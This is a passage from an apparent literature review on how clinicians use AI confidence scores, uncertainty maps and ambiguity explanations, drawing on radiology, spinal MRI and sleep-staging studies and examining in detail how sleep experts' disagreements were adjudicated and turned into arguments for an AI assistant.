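Clinicians seem to find a confidence score more helpful than some kinds of explanation. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to sort 200 research articles each by study design, such as randomised trial or systematic review. The experts saw each abstract with the model's label and its predicted probability. In most conditions, the display also marked the words the model had weighted most heavily, with a coloured background, darker text or a bar under each word.

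The experts rated the probability's helpfulness above 4 out of 5 for every type of article. They rated the emphasised words about 3 at best, and the bars between 1.6 and 1.8. When the experts saw no emphasised words, they rated their performance highest and their frustration lowest, though Carvallo and colleagues suggest this may be because that version resembled the website they were used to.

This evidence favours confidence scores, but it only reflects the experts' opinions. The study does not report how accurately the experts sorted the articles, or compare displays with and without the probability. The model was also very accurate, with an average F1 score of 0.97 in testing, so the experts would have seen few errors that a low probability could have warned them about. The emphasised words explained the model's predictions, so their low ratings do not show how the experts would have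 rated an explanation of its uncertainty.

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for a system that shows where it is uncertain. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, they trained a model to outline infected tissue on MRI scans of the spine. To estimate its uncertainty, they ran it many times on each scan, switching off different random parts of the network each time, and coloured each pixel according to the entropy of the predictions.

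Nine physicians each reviewed 30 cases, 15 with only the model's outline and 15 with both the outline and the uncertainty map, giving 270 evaluations.

| | Outline only | Outline and uncertainty map |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline (out of 5) | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant. Trust rose most among the residents, by 0.9 points, compared with 0.4 points among the most senior physicians. Because the study had only three physicians at each level of seniority, Duan and colleagues treat this trend as a hypothesis for later studies.

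The map was a useful guide to the model's errors. The model misclassified 2.1% of pixels in the third of test cases with the lowest uncertainty and 18.4% in the third with the highest. The map also highlighted the faulty region in four of the five cases where the outline was obviously wrong.

That figure of four out of five describes the map, and Duan and colleagues did not measure whether physicians noticed or corrected the faulty regions. They deliberately included ten cases with poor outlines. Calibrated trust would have fallen in those cases and risen in the good ones, but the paper reports only averages over all 30. The average rise of 0.6 points could reflect better-placed trust or more trust in every outline, including the obvious failure that the map missed.

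The shorter review time is also hard to interpret. Physicians may have gone straight to the doubtful regions, which would be a benefit, or they may have looked less carefully at the rest. Duan and colleagues suggest sending cases with low uncertainty on to automated measurement and requiring a senior specialist to review the others. At their chosen threshold, about one in ten of the outlines sent on to measurement would be unreliable.

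### Overrides without clinicians

Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, present what looks like much stronger evidence for confidence scores. They report that a framework reduced the override rate for AI diagnoses from 87.64% to 33.29% across 6,689 cardiovascular cases from a public database of hospital records. The override rate was 1.7% for diagnoses with 90–99% confidence and 99.3% for those with 70–79% confidence. They interpret this as near-complete clinical acceptance of high-confidence diagnoses.

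No clinician made any of these decisions. The patients were in hospital between 2001 and 2012. Yu and colleagues had a language model produce diagnoses from their records and state its own confidence in each. A formula then decided whether to count a diagnosis as overridden:

$$S = w_c \times \text{confidence} + w_s \times \text{similarity} + w_l \times \text{length}.$$

Similarity measures how closely the wording of the AI's diagnosis matches the diagnosis that the patient's doctors had documented. Length is scored 1 for diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters and 0.7 for all others. If *S* falls below a threshold, the case counts as an override. Both the weights and the threshold depend on the model's own rating of how clearly it explained its diagnosis.

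For a diagnosis that the model rates as moderately well explained, the formula gives a weight of 0.6 to confidence, 0.3 to similarity to what the doctors wrote, and 0.1 to length, and the threshold is 0.65. If the confidence term is 0.95 and the diagnosis has the preferred length, these two terms contribute 0.57 + 0.10 = 0.67, so the diagnosis passes whatever its similarity. If the confidence term is 0.75, they contribute only 0.55, and the diagnosis needs a similarity of at least one third to pass.

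The override rate is therefore low at high confidence largely because the formula gives confidence a weight of 0.4 to 0.6. This is not evidence of how clinicians respond to a high score. The overall fall from 87.64% to 33.29% also came from adjusting the framework's parameters, not from a change in anyone's behaviour. Yu and colleagues say they plan to compare the framework's overrides with those of physicians in real time.

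The framework could still be useful as an explicit rule for deciding which outputs to hold back. However, the similarity term compares the system's answer with the doctors' diagnosis, so it would need a substitute for new patients, whom the doctors have not yet diagnosed.

The paper's introduction also repeats the claim by Rezaeian and colleagues that high confidence scores increased trust and led to overreliance. It only cites their paper, so the two papers are not separate evidence for the claim.

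### Combining a score with one's own reading

In the breast ultrasound and melanoma experiments, clinicians with AI support were less accurate than the AI alone. In the label-only stage of the ultrasound experiment, clinicians got 73.8% of diagnoses right, compared with the system's overall accuracy of 81%. In the melanoma experiment, dermatologists were 73.2% accurate with explanations, while the system was 81% accurate on the test set from which the study drew its images.

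An experiment with professional radiologists suggests why. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied how radiologists combine AI predictions with what they already know in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023). *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, a separate analysis of 140 radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases, describes the main design. Each of 107 radiologists read 60 cases, 15 in each of four conditions: with or without AI, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers randomized the order of the conditions and the assignment of cases, which avoids the problems of a fixed sequence.

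The AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the predictions did not help because radiologists gave them too little weight and wrongly treated them as statistically independent of their own information.

Bayes' rule shows what they should do instead. For a disease *D*, a radiologist's own reading *r* and an AI prediction *a*,

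$$\frac{P(D \mid r,a)}{P(\text{not } D \mid r,a)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(r \mid D)}{P(r \mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(a \mid r, D)}{P(a \mid r, \text{not } D)} .$$

The last factor measures what the AI adds to what the radiologist has already seen. Treating the AI as independent means leaving *r* out of that factor.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance of pneumonia. A shadow on the X-ray raises her odds to 3 to 1, or 75%, and the AI also reports 75%. If the AI responded only to the same shadow, it adds no new evidence, and she should stay at 75%. If she treats its prediction as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds to 9 to 1 and arrives at 90%.

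Now suppose her own reading puts the probability of pneumonia at 25%, while the AI reports 90% because of a detail she missed. If the two readings are independent, she should multiply their odds, 1 to 3 and 9 to 1, to get 3 to 1, or 75%. If she gave the AI's evidence half its proper weight, by using the square root of its odds (3 to 1), she would end up at 50%.

A clinician can't work out the right adjustment from the score alone, because even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't show whether it rests on evidence she has already taken into account. An explanation that identifies the evidence could in principle help her avoid counting it twice, but this experiment's results do not show that it would.

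Agarwal and colleagues argue instead that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is best to give each case either to a human or to the AI, and only rarely to a human with AI assistance. A confidence score could still help decide whether a case goes to a radiologist or the AI, much as sleep researchers use scores to select the stretches of a recording that an expert should recheck. The radiologist would then not need to combine the score with her own reading.

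## How sleep experts' disagreements were turned into explanations

A system can explain an ambiguous case in clinical terms only if someone has recorded how experts argue about such cases. A research group based mainly at the University of Waterloo in Canada collected these arguments from sleep technologists, the specialists who score overnight sleep recordings. Technologists often disagree, and they can base their arguments on detailed written rules.

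### Scoring a night of sleep

During an overnight sleep study, sensors record brain waves (EEG), eye movements and muscle tone in the chin. The *General Instructions* for the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) scoring test also list channels for the heart, legs, snoring, airflow and breathing movements. A technologist assigns each 30-second segment of the recording, called an epoch, to one of five stages. A seven-hour recording has 840 epochs. Doctors use the sequence of stages, called a hypnogram, to help diagnose sleep disorders and some neurological diseases.

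| Stage | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| Wake | Alpha rhythm (regular waves that appear when a person rests with closed eyes), or eye blinks |
| N1, the lightest sleep | Weak, irregular waves (low-amplitude, mixed-frequency activity) replace the alpha rhythm |
| N2 | Sleep spindles (short bursts of faster waves) or K-complexes (single large waves) |
| N3, the deepest sleep | Slow waves |
| REM | Rapid eye movements, a slack chin and low-amplitude, mixed-frequency activity |

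Under the AASM's scoring manual, when an epoch contains more than one stage, the technologist chooses the one that takes up most of it. If a patient is awake for the first 14 seconds and in N1 for the other 16, the epoch counts as N1. A colleague who places the change two seconds later will score the same epoch as Wake.

The change from one sleep stage to the next often has no exact moment. Schaekermann, Law and colleagues, in *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, point out that a transition can take minutes and that distant parts of the brain can be in different states at the same time. They suspect that some of the ambiguity comes from forcing these transitional states into a single category. Gerardy, Kuna and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach for Determining the Reliability of Manual and Digital Scoring*, likewise attribute most of the variation between scorers to epochs with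 features of more than one stage.

### How often experts disagree

The usual figure for agreement in sleep staging is 82.6%, which is how often scorers chose the same stage as the majority. It comes from *The American Academy of Sleep Medicine Inter-scorer Reliability Program* (Rosenberg and Van Hout, 2013), an analysis of more than 3.2 million scoring decisions by more than 2,500 scorers on 1,800 epochs.

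The 82.6% figure is the average agreement with the majority score, though researchers sometimes cite it as the rate at which two experts agree with each other, which would be lower. For example, if 80 of 100 scorers choose N2 for an epoch and 20 choose N1, average agreement with the majority is 80%, but two scorers picked at random agree 68% of the time.

Unanimity is much rarer. *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity* (2023) covers 95 recordings in three datasets. All scorers chose the same stage for 46% of epochs in the dataset with six scorers, 38% with nine, and 32% with twelve. Some of this decline is to be expected because each additional scorer might disagree, and the recordings also differed between datasets.

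The same paper tested an automatic scoring system that gives a probability for every sleep stage. These probabilities closely matched how the human scorers split their votes, with a correlation of 0.91. A technologist can therefore use them to estimate how much scorers are likely to disagree about an epoch.

No independent test can show which sleep stage is correct, so being correct usually means agreeing with a panel of experts. The AASM judges automatic systems against 11 experienced scorers (nine technologists and two physicians).

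### Face-to-face discussions

Schaekermann and colleagues in the Waterloo group began by having three technologists independently score eight two-hour excerpts, half from healthy people and half from patients with Parkinson's disease. The excerpts contained transitions known to be difficult for experts. The technologists disagreed on 29% of the 1,920 epochs, then met to discuss 30 of the disputed ones.

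The experts could declare an epoch irresolvable, but they reached a unanimous decision on all 30. Two sources of disagreement came up most often. Some epochs contained several sleep stages, and the experts differed over which was dominant. Experts had also magnified the signals to different degrees in the scoring software, so they saw different patterns in the same data.

The order of the epochs also mattered. In three of the 30 cases, the disagreement disappeared once the experts had settled a nearby earlier epoch. In three cases, an expert's decision depended on how many times she had been through the recording, because a patient's typical patterns may only become clear towards the end of the night.

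The meeting itself may have influenced the unanimous decisions as much as the recordings did. The group later reported that jokes about people's scoring styles had distracted from the discussion, and that participants who were the most dominant or seemed the most expert had sometimes swayed it. For its larger study, the group moved the discussion online and hid participants' identities.

### Structured adjudication

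Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, recruited 36 sleep technologists and randomly divided them into 12 panels of three. Each panel scored one full night of sleep from one patient. Three patients were healthy, three had Parkinson's disease, three had Alzheimer's disease and three had sleep apnoea.

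The panel members first scored the whole night independently. The software then picked out the 4,543 of 10,349 epochs (44%) on which they did not all agree.

The experts took turns reviewing these disputed epochs, each on their own schedule. They could see how everyone had voted and what earlier reviewers had argued. For each epoch, the reviewer chose a stage again, had to cite at least one scoring rule in support, and could add a comment. An epoch counted as resolved if all three experts ended up choosing the same stage.

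To make the arguments comparable, the group had rewritten the AASM manual as 36 rules of the form "if A and B are present, score X". A reviewer who cited a rule also had to rate whether each of its conditions was met, as "no", "unlikely", "likely" or "yes". The software could then store each argument as a sleep stage, a rule and the ratings of that rule's conditions.

After all three reviews, the experts agreed on 84% of epochs, up from 56%. They still disagreed on 1,667 epochs, 37% of those originally in dispute. Some of these may have been resolvable, because each expert had only one turn. The first reviewer saw the others' votes but not their arguments, and could not change her vote once the others had explained theirs. But some experts may have given way without being convinced.

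The study also had no comparison group that only rescored the disputed epochs, so some of the gain in agreement may come from taking another look or seeing the votes rather than from the arguments.

*Capturing Expert Arguments from Medical Adjudication Discussions in a Machine-readable Format* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) describes a smaller pilot that compared rule-based arguments with free comments. Agreement rose from about 63% to 86% in the three panels that cited rules, and from about 66% to 83% in the three that wrote freely. But the panels that cited rules scored only patients with Parkinson's disease, and the others scored only healthy people, so the pilot can't show which format works better. It suggests that experts can still reach agreement when they have to argue in a form that a computer can process.

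### One epoch with two arguments

The pilot paper illustrates the format with an epoch that one expert scores as Wake and another as N1.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Wake | N1 |
| Rule | Score Wake if there is no alpha rhythm but there are eye blinks | If the patient produces an alpha rhythm, score N1 when low-amplitude, mixed-frequency activity replaces it for more than half of the epoch |
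| Condition rated "yes" | The alpha rhythm is absent | The other activity has replaced it for more than half of the epoch |
| Condition rated "likely" | Eye blinks are present | The patient produces an alpha rhythm |

Both experts think the alpha rhythm has gone, but they interpret its absence differently. People lose the rhythm when they fall asleep, but also when they open their eyes. Expert A thinks she can see blinks, which suggest that the patient is awake with open eyes. Expert B sees the brain activity of someone falling asleep.

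A technologist can use the "likely" ratings to decide what to check. She could look more closely at the eye channels to see whether the movements really are blinks, and look elsewhere in the recording for an alpha rhythm, because Expert B's rule applies only to patients who produce one. If the blinks are real and the patient produces an alpha rhythm, both rules apply, and the dispute is over which should take precedence.

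A confidence score for this epoch might be "N1, 55%". An ambiguity explanation built from the two arguments might be "low-amplitude, mixed-frequency activity has replaced the alpha rhythm, which supports N1, but possible eye blinks support Wake".

### Sources of disagreement

Schaekermann and colleagues used thousands of disputed epochs to estimate which circumstances made disagreement more likely and which made it harder to resolve. The table shows some of their results, converted to odds ratios. A value of 2 means the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were twice as high, and a dash means the study found no significant association.

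| | Initial disagreement | Still unresolved after review |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members with different levels of experience | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Only some members held the standard credential | – | 0.4 |
| Only some members used the frequency filter | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Only some members adjusted the signals' magnification | 1.2 | – |
| Parkinson's disease, compared with healthy | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Alzheimer's disease, compared with healthy | 1.3 | – |
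| Brain signal more complex overall | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Brain signal changes more within the epoch | – | 1.7 |

The results for experience, credentials and disease are less certain than they might seem from the number of epochs. Each panel scored only one patient, so the study has 12 combinations of panel and patient, with three patients per condition. One panel whose members disagreed unusually often could make a disease look ambiguous. The evidence on software settings and signal properties is somewhat better because these could vary from epoch to epoch.

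The finding about magnification is consistent with what the technologists had said in person. Experts initially disagreed more when their magnification settings differed, but this difference had no detectable effect on whether they could resolve the disagreement. Disagreements were harder to resolve for epochs in which the signal changed over time, as one would expect if the patient was between two sleep stages.

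Expert disagreement is an imperfect sign of ambiguity. If two technologists disagree because only one has switched on a filter, the useful advice is to try the filter. Telling a clinician that the recording itself supports two sleep stages would be misleading.

The largest associations involved the features that experts cited. When only some panel members mentioned slow waves, the odds that the epoch would stay unresolved were more than 150 times higher. The odds were about nine times higher for low-amplitude, mixed-frequency activity and about five times higher for the alpha rhythm. When only some members mentioned a major body movement, the odds were lower, and such epochs were usually resolved. A movement may be easy to accept once someone has pointed it out, while judging slow waves is more a matter of degree.

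Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that these features explain persistent disagreement better than the experts' backgrounds or software settings do. However, the way the study measured the features biases the comparison in their favour. Experts who end on different stages will usually cite different rules, which involve different features. If one expert settles on N3 and the other two on N2, slow waves will normally appear in only one of the arguments. The epoch is then unresolved, and by the study's definition it also has a disagreement about slow waves.

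This circularity weakens the claim about causes, but it matters less for writing an explanation, which needs to identify the evidence the experts disagree about. The cited rules do that whether or not the evidence caused the disagreement.

### Effects on clinical measures

Changing the stage of a single epoch rarely matters to a patient, but doctors also use totals for the whole night. After adjudication, the share of sleep scored as REM fell significantly. The changes in individual recordings ranged from a fall of 7.5 percentage points, or about half an hour in seven hours of sleep, to a rise of 1.4 points.

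REM sleep is often reduced in Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease and sleep apnoea, and doctors can use its return as a sign that apnoea treatment is working. Diagnosing REM sleep behaviour disorder, which carries a high risk of later Parkinson's disease, also depends on identifying REM sleep correctly. The study didn't follow any treatment decisions, so it shows only that adjudication can change a number that doctors use.

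It is also unclear whether the new number is better. The experts rated the adjudicated hypnogram as more trustworthy than their own first attempt, but they had helped produce it. One wrote, "Sometimes I still disagreed. Other times I changed my perspective." Another thought "truly subjective cases" should be recognised as such, which is also the reason for explaining ambiguity to clinicians instead of giving them only the majority vote.

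Adjudication is too expensive to use for every patient. The researchers paid each expert $112.50, or almost $340 for a night scored by three people. They suggest training models on the experts' recorded arguments, so that software could identify ambiguous epochs in new sleep recordings and the rules or evidence in dispute. The study did not test whether a model could produce such explanations.

### Generalists reading specialists' discussions

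Arguments that help experts agree may not help someone who wasn't part of the discussion. Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, tested this with photographs of the retina. Ten certified eye care professionals read discussions between retina specialists, who had more specialised training than they did.

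Three retina specialists had previously labelled 499 photographs, disagreed on 170, and discussed those in writing until they agreed or reached a limit on rounds. The researchers sorted the disputed photographs by the reason for the disagreement and formed 36 pairs, with the two photographs in each pair sharing a reason and a final diagnosis. They put one photograph from each pair in a training set and the other in a test set.

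The generalists first checked the training photographs for four conditions: retinal damage from diabetes, retinal damage from high blood pressure, a blocked retinal vein and a blocked retinal artery. They then reviewed the photographs on which their answers differed from the specialists'. One group saw only the correct answers, while the other also saw the specialists' discussion. Finally, both groups judged the test photographs without help.

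| | Answers only | Answers and discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agreed that they understood the reasoning and could explain it | 17.5% of reviews | 49.1% of reviews |
| Would change how they judge images | 40.8% of reviews | 55.3% of reviews |
| Change in accuracy for a blocked artery | +1.7 percentage points | +10.6 percentage points |

Readers clearly felt that the discussions made the answers easier to understand, though some discussions were more useful than others. Readers gave mixed ratings to one discussion full of vague and uncertain phrases, and to another that consisted of a single comment.

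Accuracy for a blocked artery rose from 83% to 93% in the group that read the discussions, a significantly larger gain than in the other group. The study found no difference between the groups for the other three conditions, and readers of the discussions stayed at 61% for diabetic damage, 64% for damage from high blood pressure and 83% for a blocked vein. The one significant result is encouraging but could easily be due to chance, because the study had ten participants and tested four conditions.

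The comments help explain how the discussions could be useful. Some readers had missed a feature and planned to look for it in future. Others had seen it but used a different threshold for calling it disease. One reader still thought a sign of high blood pressure was less prominent than the specialists did, but added, "I can see why they might have thought that." This reader understood the other interpretation without adopting it, which is what an ambiguity explanation is meant to allow.

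Reading the discussions also lowered the generalists' confidence on the test photographs and made the cases seem harder, contrary to the researchers' predictions. The researchers suggest that the correct answers alone did not show how contentious the cases were. Lower confidence may have been appropriate for readers who were wrong more than a third of the time about two of the conditions, but the paper does not compare the fall in confidence on right and wrong answers, which would be needed to show this.

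The experiment suggests that other clinicians can learn from experts' reasons, and perhaps apply what they learn to new cases. But it tested the reasons as teaching material. The generalists read them after answering, alongside a key showing which side had prevailed. A clinician with an ambiguous case needs the reasons before deciding and has no key. Experienced specialists might also gain less, because they may already know the arguments.

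The generalists also had no AI output to accept or reject, so the experiment could not test overreliance or calibrated trust. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity*, Schaekermann (2020) later used experts' recorded arguments in a simulated AI assistant that explains why a case is ambiguous.

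## Scores and ambiguity explanations compared in sleep scoring

Software can assign a sleep stage to every epoch of a recording, but a technologist still has to decide which labels to check. Several research teams have used confidence scores to select those labels. Schaekermann's simulated assistant also showed experts a confidence score, but it marked the epochs on which experts would probably disagree and presented the arguments for each stage as well.

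### Using entropy to choose what to check

The 2021 paper *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support* makes the basic case for numerical uncertainty scores. Its software used a single EEG channel to stage 20 overnight recordings, half from healthy people and half from people with sleep apnoea. It gave each epoch a probability for each of the five sleep stages. The researchers calculated the entropy of those probabilities and flagged every epoch above 1 bit, the entropy when two stages are equally likely and the other three are ruled out. A technologist then staged the flagged epochs using all the channels, and the researchers kept the software's labels for the rest.

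The researchers compared the result with a full manual scoring of the same night. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of epochs that received the same stage in both scorings and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

According to the abstract, the method raised kappa by an average of 0.28 over the software alone and took 60% less time than full manual review. The 0.28 gain comes from a best case the researchers calculated, not from the technologist's review. In that best case, they replaced the label of every flagged epoch with the one from the full manual scoring. The table shows the paper's results averaged over the 20 recordings.

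| | Mean kappa |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.55 |
| Technologist reviewed all flagged epochs | 0.54 |
| Review limited to clinically relevant doubts | 0.64 |
| Manual label substituted in all flagged epochs | 0.83 |

When the technologist reviewed all the flagged epochs, agreement rose in 11 recordings, fell in seven and stayed the same in two. The largest fall, from 0.55 to 0.15, came in a patient with severe apnoea, for whom the software had flagged 81% of the night. Even without that patient, the mean would have risen only from 0.55 to 0.56.

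The researchers' explanation is that people find the same epochs difficult. Entropy directed the technologist to epochs that could reasonably be staged in two ways, and she often chose a different stage from the person who had scored the full night. The score identified doubtful epochs but didn't help her decide how to stage them.

Agreement improved when the researchers counted only doubts that matter clinically, such as REM versus N3, and left out notoriously difficult ones, such as Wake versus N1. But they describe this filter as depending on which stages "the truth" lay between, so it may have relied on the full manual scoring, which a clinic would not have for a new patient.

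The time saving is more convincing. The technologist needed an average of 27 minutes per recording, because the software flagged only about 40% of epochs. The saving was smaller for people with apnoea, who most needed the test, because the software flagged 39–81% of their epochs, compared with 18–38% in healthy people.

Entropy also missed some errors. About a third of the software's labels were wrong, and these had a higher average entropy (1.07 bits) than the correct ones (0.63 bits). The pattern was reversed for N1, where wrong labels averaged 1.11 bits and correct ones 1.32. A technologist who relied on entropy would tend to check correct N1 labels and skip wrong ones.

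The technologist received the flagged epochs without any label. The researchers suggest that software could instead show the two most likely stages, such as "Wake or N1", so that the clinician can decide whether the difference matters for this patient. The clinician would then know which stages are in doubt, but not which features of the recording support each one.

### Selective review with a stronger model

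Bechny, Monachino and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Practice*, applied the same idea to U-Sleep, a neural network for sleep staging. They trained it on 19,578 recordings from open databases, then refined and tested it on another 8,832 from a hospital in Bern.

Neural networks often assign high probabilities to wrong labels, so Bechny and colleagues trained a second, much smaller network to estimate how far to trust U-Sleep. They trained it to predict the probability that U-Sleep gave to the physician's choice of stage. If U-Sleep gives N2 70% and N1 20%, and the physician chose N1, the small network should output 20%. It also uses the neighbouring epochs, because a stage is harder to identify near a transition.

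Given a random correct U-Sleep label and a random incorrect one, the small network assigns lower confidence to the incorrect one about 83–86% of the time. Bechny and colleagues calculate that a physician who started with the least certain epochs would need to review fewer than 29% of all epochs to raise kappa from 0.74–0.79 to at least 0.90.

This is again a best case, because the calculation uses recordings that physicians had already scored and assumes that a physician who reviews an uncertain epoch will choose the archived stage. The technologist in the entropy study did not do this. The assumption is more reasonable here because the aim is to match the "scoring taste" of the physician responsible for the patient, who should agree with their own earlier scoring most of the time.

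Bechny and colleagues put the usual agreement between scorers at about 76%. A system whose kappa shows almost perfect agreement with one physician therefore reproduces her scoring habits, including those her colleagues would dispute. To judge whether an epoch is ambiguous, a technologist needs an estimate of how other experts would score it.

### Models that disagree where experts do

Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues (2025), in *SLEEPYLAND*, tested whether disagreement among models can provide that estimate. They combined three types of neural network, each trained on different selections of EEG and eye-movement channels, into one ensemble. They ran it on 80 recordings outside the training data, each scored by five physicians. For every epoch, they calculated the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction and how far the individual models' predictions diverged.

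Both kinds of measure were higher for epochs on which the physicians disagreed. The best area under the curve was 0.828, which means the measure was higher for a disputed epoch than for an undisputed one in about 83% of such pairs.

The effect on a night's scoring depends on where the software sets its threshold. Suppose that 370 of the night's 840 epochs are disputed, roughly the share in the Waterloo group's panels, and that the measure follows bell curves of equal width for disputed and undisputed epochs. A threshold with the same error rate for both groups would then flag about 277 of the disputed epochs and 118 of the 470 undisputed ones. About three in ten warnings would be false, and about a quarter of the disputed epochs would carry no warning.

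The result also complicates the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The standard decomposition treats disagreement among models as epistemic, while disagreement among experts usually suggests that the recording is ambiguous. If the two tend to occur in the same epochs, disagreement among models doesn't necessarily mean that they lack training.

The ensemble of Dei Rossi and colleagues also matched the physicians' consensus better than the best individual physician did. On the recordings from healthy people, its F1 score averaged over the five stages was 85.2%, compared with 80.8% for the best physician. This may help explain why reviewing uncertain epochs can improve scoring less than expected. When a technologist overrules a good ensemble on an epoch that experts dispute, her score may be the minority view.

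There is similar evidence for arousals, the brief shifts in brain activity that interrupt sleep. The medical news outlet AJMC describes a model that researchers compared with ten scorers. Of the arousals that the model missed, 89.1% had been marked by only a minority of the scorers. AJMC takes this as a sign that the model errs on the same ambiguous cases that divide people. But if most arousals marked by any scorer were marked by only a minority, a model that missed arousals at random would produce a similar percentage.

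Some sleep researchers want clinicians to see the probabilities. In myScience's *How these sleep scientists are embracing uncertainty*, Overeem proposes replacing the single sleep stage with probabilities such as "80 percent N1 sleep, 10 percent N3 sleep". Plotted across the night, these could reveal unstable sleep in a patient who wakes up tired but whose ordinary hypnogram looks normal. Numbers suit this purpose better than written explanations, because a doctor can take in 840 sets of probabilities on one graph but could not read 840 explanations.

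When a technologist has to decide how to score one epoch, an ensemble can show her that colleagues would disagree, but not what they would disagree about, such as whether a deflection in the eye channel is a blink.

### A score with and without arguments

*Ambiguity-aware AI Assistants for Medical Data Analysis* (Schaekermann, 2020) compared two simulated assistants that helped experts label medical time series, the type of data in a sleep recording. The conventional assistant gave only a suggested label and a numerical estimate of its uncertainty. The ambiguity-aware assistant also highlighted cases likely to divide experts and presented arguments for the competing labels.

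For the epoch that one technologist scored as Wake and another as N1, the conventional assistant would show only a label and a confidence score, while the ambiguity-aware one would add a highlight and both technologists' arguments.

Schaekermann used real discussions between experts, rather than a model, to identify ambiguous cases. This made it possible to study how people respond to such an assistant before anyone had built one. But the highlights were probably more reliable than those a working system could produce. An ensemble as good as that of Dei Rossi and colleagues would still give many false warnings, and technologists who noticed them might start to ignore the other warnings.

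### More review of contentious cases

Experts reviewed a significantly larger share of the contentious cases with the ambiguity-aware assistant than with the conventional one. Both assistants showed numerical uncertainty with their labels, so the experts already had some indication of which labels were doubtful, but the additional information still changed which cases they examined.

One possible reason is that a technologist who sees 55%, 62% and 71% has to choose her own cut-off, while a highlight is based on a cut-off already chosen for her. If that is the only reason, developers could get the same benefit by colouring every label below 65%, without giving any arguments. Alternatively, the highlight may have conveyed information that the percentage did not, since a model can be uncertain about an epoch that any technologist would find easy.

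Reviewing more contentious cases does not always help. Suppose a technologist has time to check 200 of a night's 840 epochs, and 150 of the 840 are contentious. If she reviews all 150, she can check only 50 of the other 690, where all her colleagues would recognise any mistake. When she changes a contentious label, she may only replace one defensible stage with another.

The extra attention is more useful when the disputed epochs affect the diagnosis. A technologist looking for REM sleep behaviour disorder would want to examine disputed REM epochs even if that meant missing a few obvious errors elsewhere.

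Schaekermann's thesis concludes that this kind of assistant can help people "triage and trust" an AI's labels. The review finding supports the claim about triage. Trust is a more complicated goal, because an argument against the suggested label should make an expert trust that label less. This is useful if it happens mainly when the label is wrong.

### Relevant and random arguments

Schaekermann also found that the relevance of the assistant's arguments affected how accurately experts revised the suggested labels. The arguments came from scoring guidelines, and either experts had selected them or the software had picked them at random. Revisions were presumably more accurate with the arguments that experts had selected.

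Random arguments are a good control because they look like relevant ones and take about as long to read. If any text about the scoring rules were enough to make experts think harder, random arguments would have worked as well as relevant ones. Relevant arguments worked better, which suggests that experts understood their content and acted on it.

It does not show that relevant arguments are better than none. The figures below are invented, and each row has the same gap between random and relevant arguments.

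| | No arguments | Random arguments | Relevant arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant arguments help | 70% correct | 70% correct | 80% correct |
| Random arguments mislead | 80% correct | 70% correct | 80% correct |
| All arguments distract | 85% correct | 70% correct | 80% correct |

A hospital should want the explanations in the situation shown in the top row, would gain nothing from them in the middle row, and should reject them in the bottom row. To tell these situations apart, the experiment would need to measure accuracy on the same cases without arguments.

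The conventional assistant, which provides no arguments, is a poor baseline for judging whether arguments help. Experts using the other assistant reviewed more contentious cases, which are harder to get right, so their accuracy on the labels they chose to revise could be lower even if the arguments helped with every one. A fair comparison would have all experts review the same cases, or would score the final labels for the whole recording.

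Accuracy here can only mean agreement with other experts. If a panel produced both the reference labels and the arguments, experts may have guessed the panel's label from a relevant argument. This would raise their measured accuracy without necessarily improving their understanding of the epoch.

A working assistant would have to select its own arguments, and it would sometimes select the wrong ones. It would then resemble the random version in the experiment, fluently citing official rules that have little to do with the epoch on the screen. Developers would therefore need to test how often the assistant selects the right rules, separately from how often it suggests the right stage.

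### Separating the parts of the display

Both assistants showed a confidence score, but only one added a highlight and a set of arguments. That assistant did better, which suggests that the additions help when shown with a score, but not that words work better than numbers. Because the highlight and the arguments appeared together, the experiment could not separate their effects. Further versions of the display could test each one separately.

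| Display | Included | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Yes | Baseline |
| Score and highlight | No | Whether a warning alone increases review |
| Score, highlight and arguments | Yes | Effect of the whole package |
| Highlight and arguments, no score | No | Whether the number is still needed |

The most useful addition to the comparison would be the score with a highlight but no arguments. If experts reviewed as many contentious cases with it as with the full display, the highlight would explain the review finding, and the arguments would be worth including only if they improved accuracy. Highlights would cost less, because an ensemble can generate them from disagreement among its members, while arguments require either expensive discussions between experts or a model that has learned from them.

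To compare numbers with words directly, researchers would have to remove the score from one display and make both displays equally informative about which labels are doubtful. Otherwise, a display of highlights and arguments could perform better simply because its highlights identified doubtful labels more accurately than the other display's percentages.

### Help from the start or as a later check

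Researchers also have to decide when the clinician sees the system's output. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professional sleep scorers, each with at least four years of experience in sleep diagnostics, to mark arousals in about three hours of sleep from each of four patients. For two patients, the scorers had the AI's suggestions from the start. For the other two, they marked the recording on their own and then revised their work with the suggestions in view.

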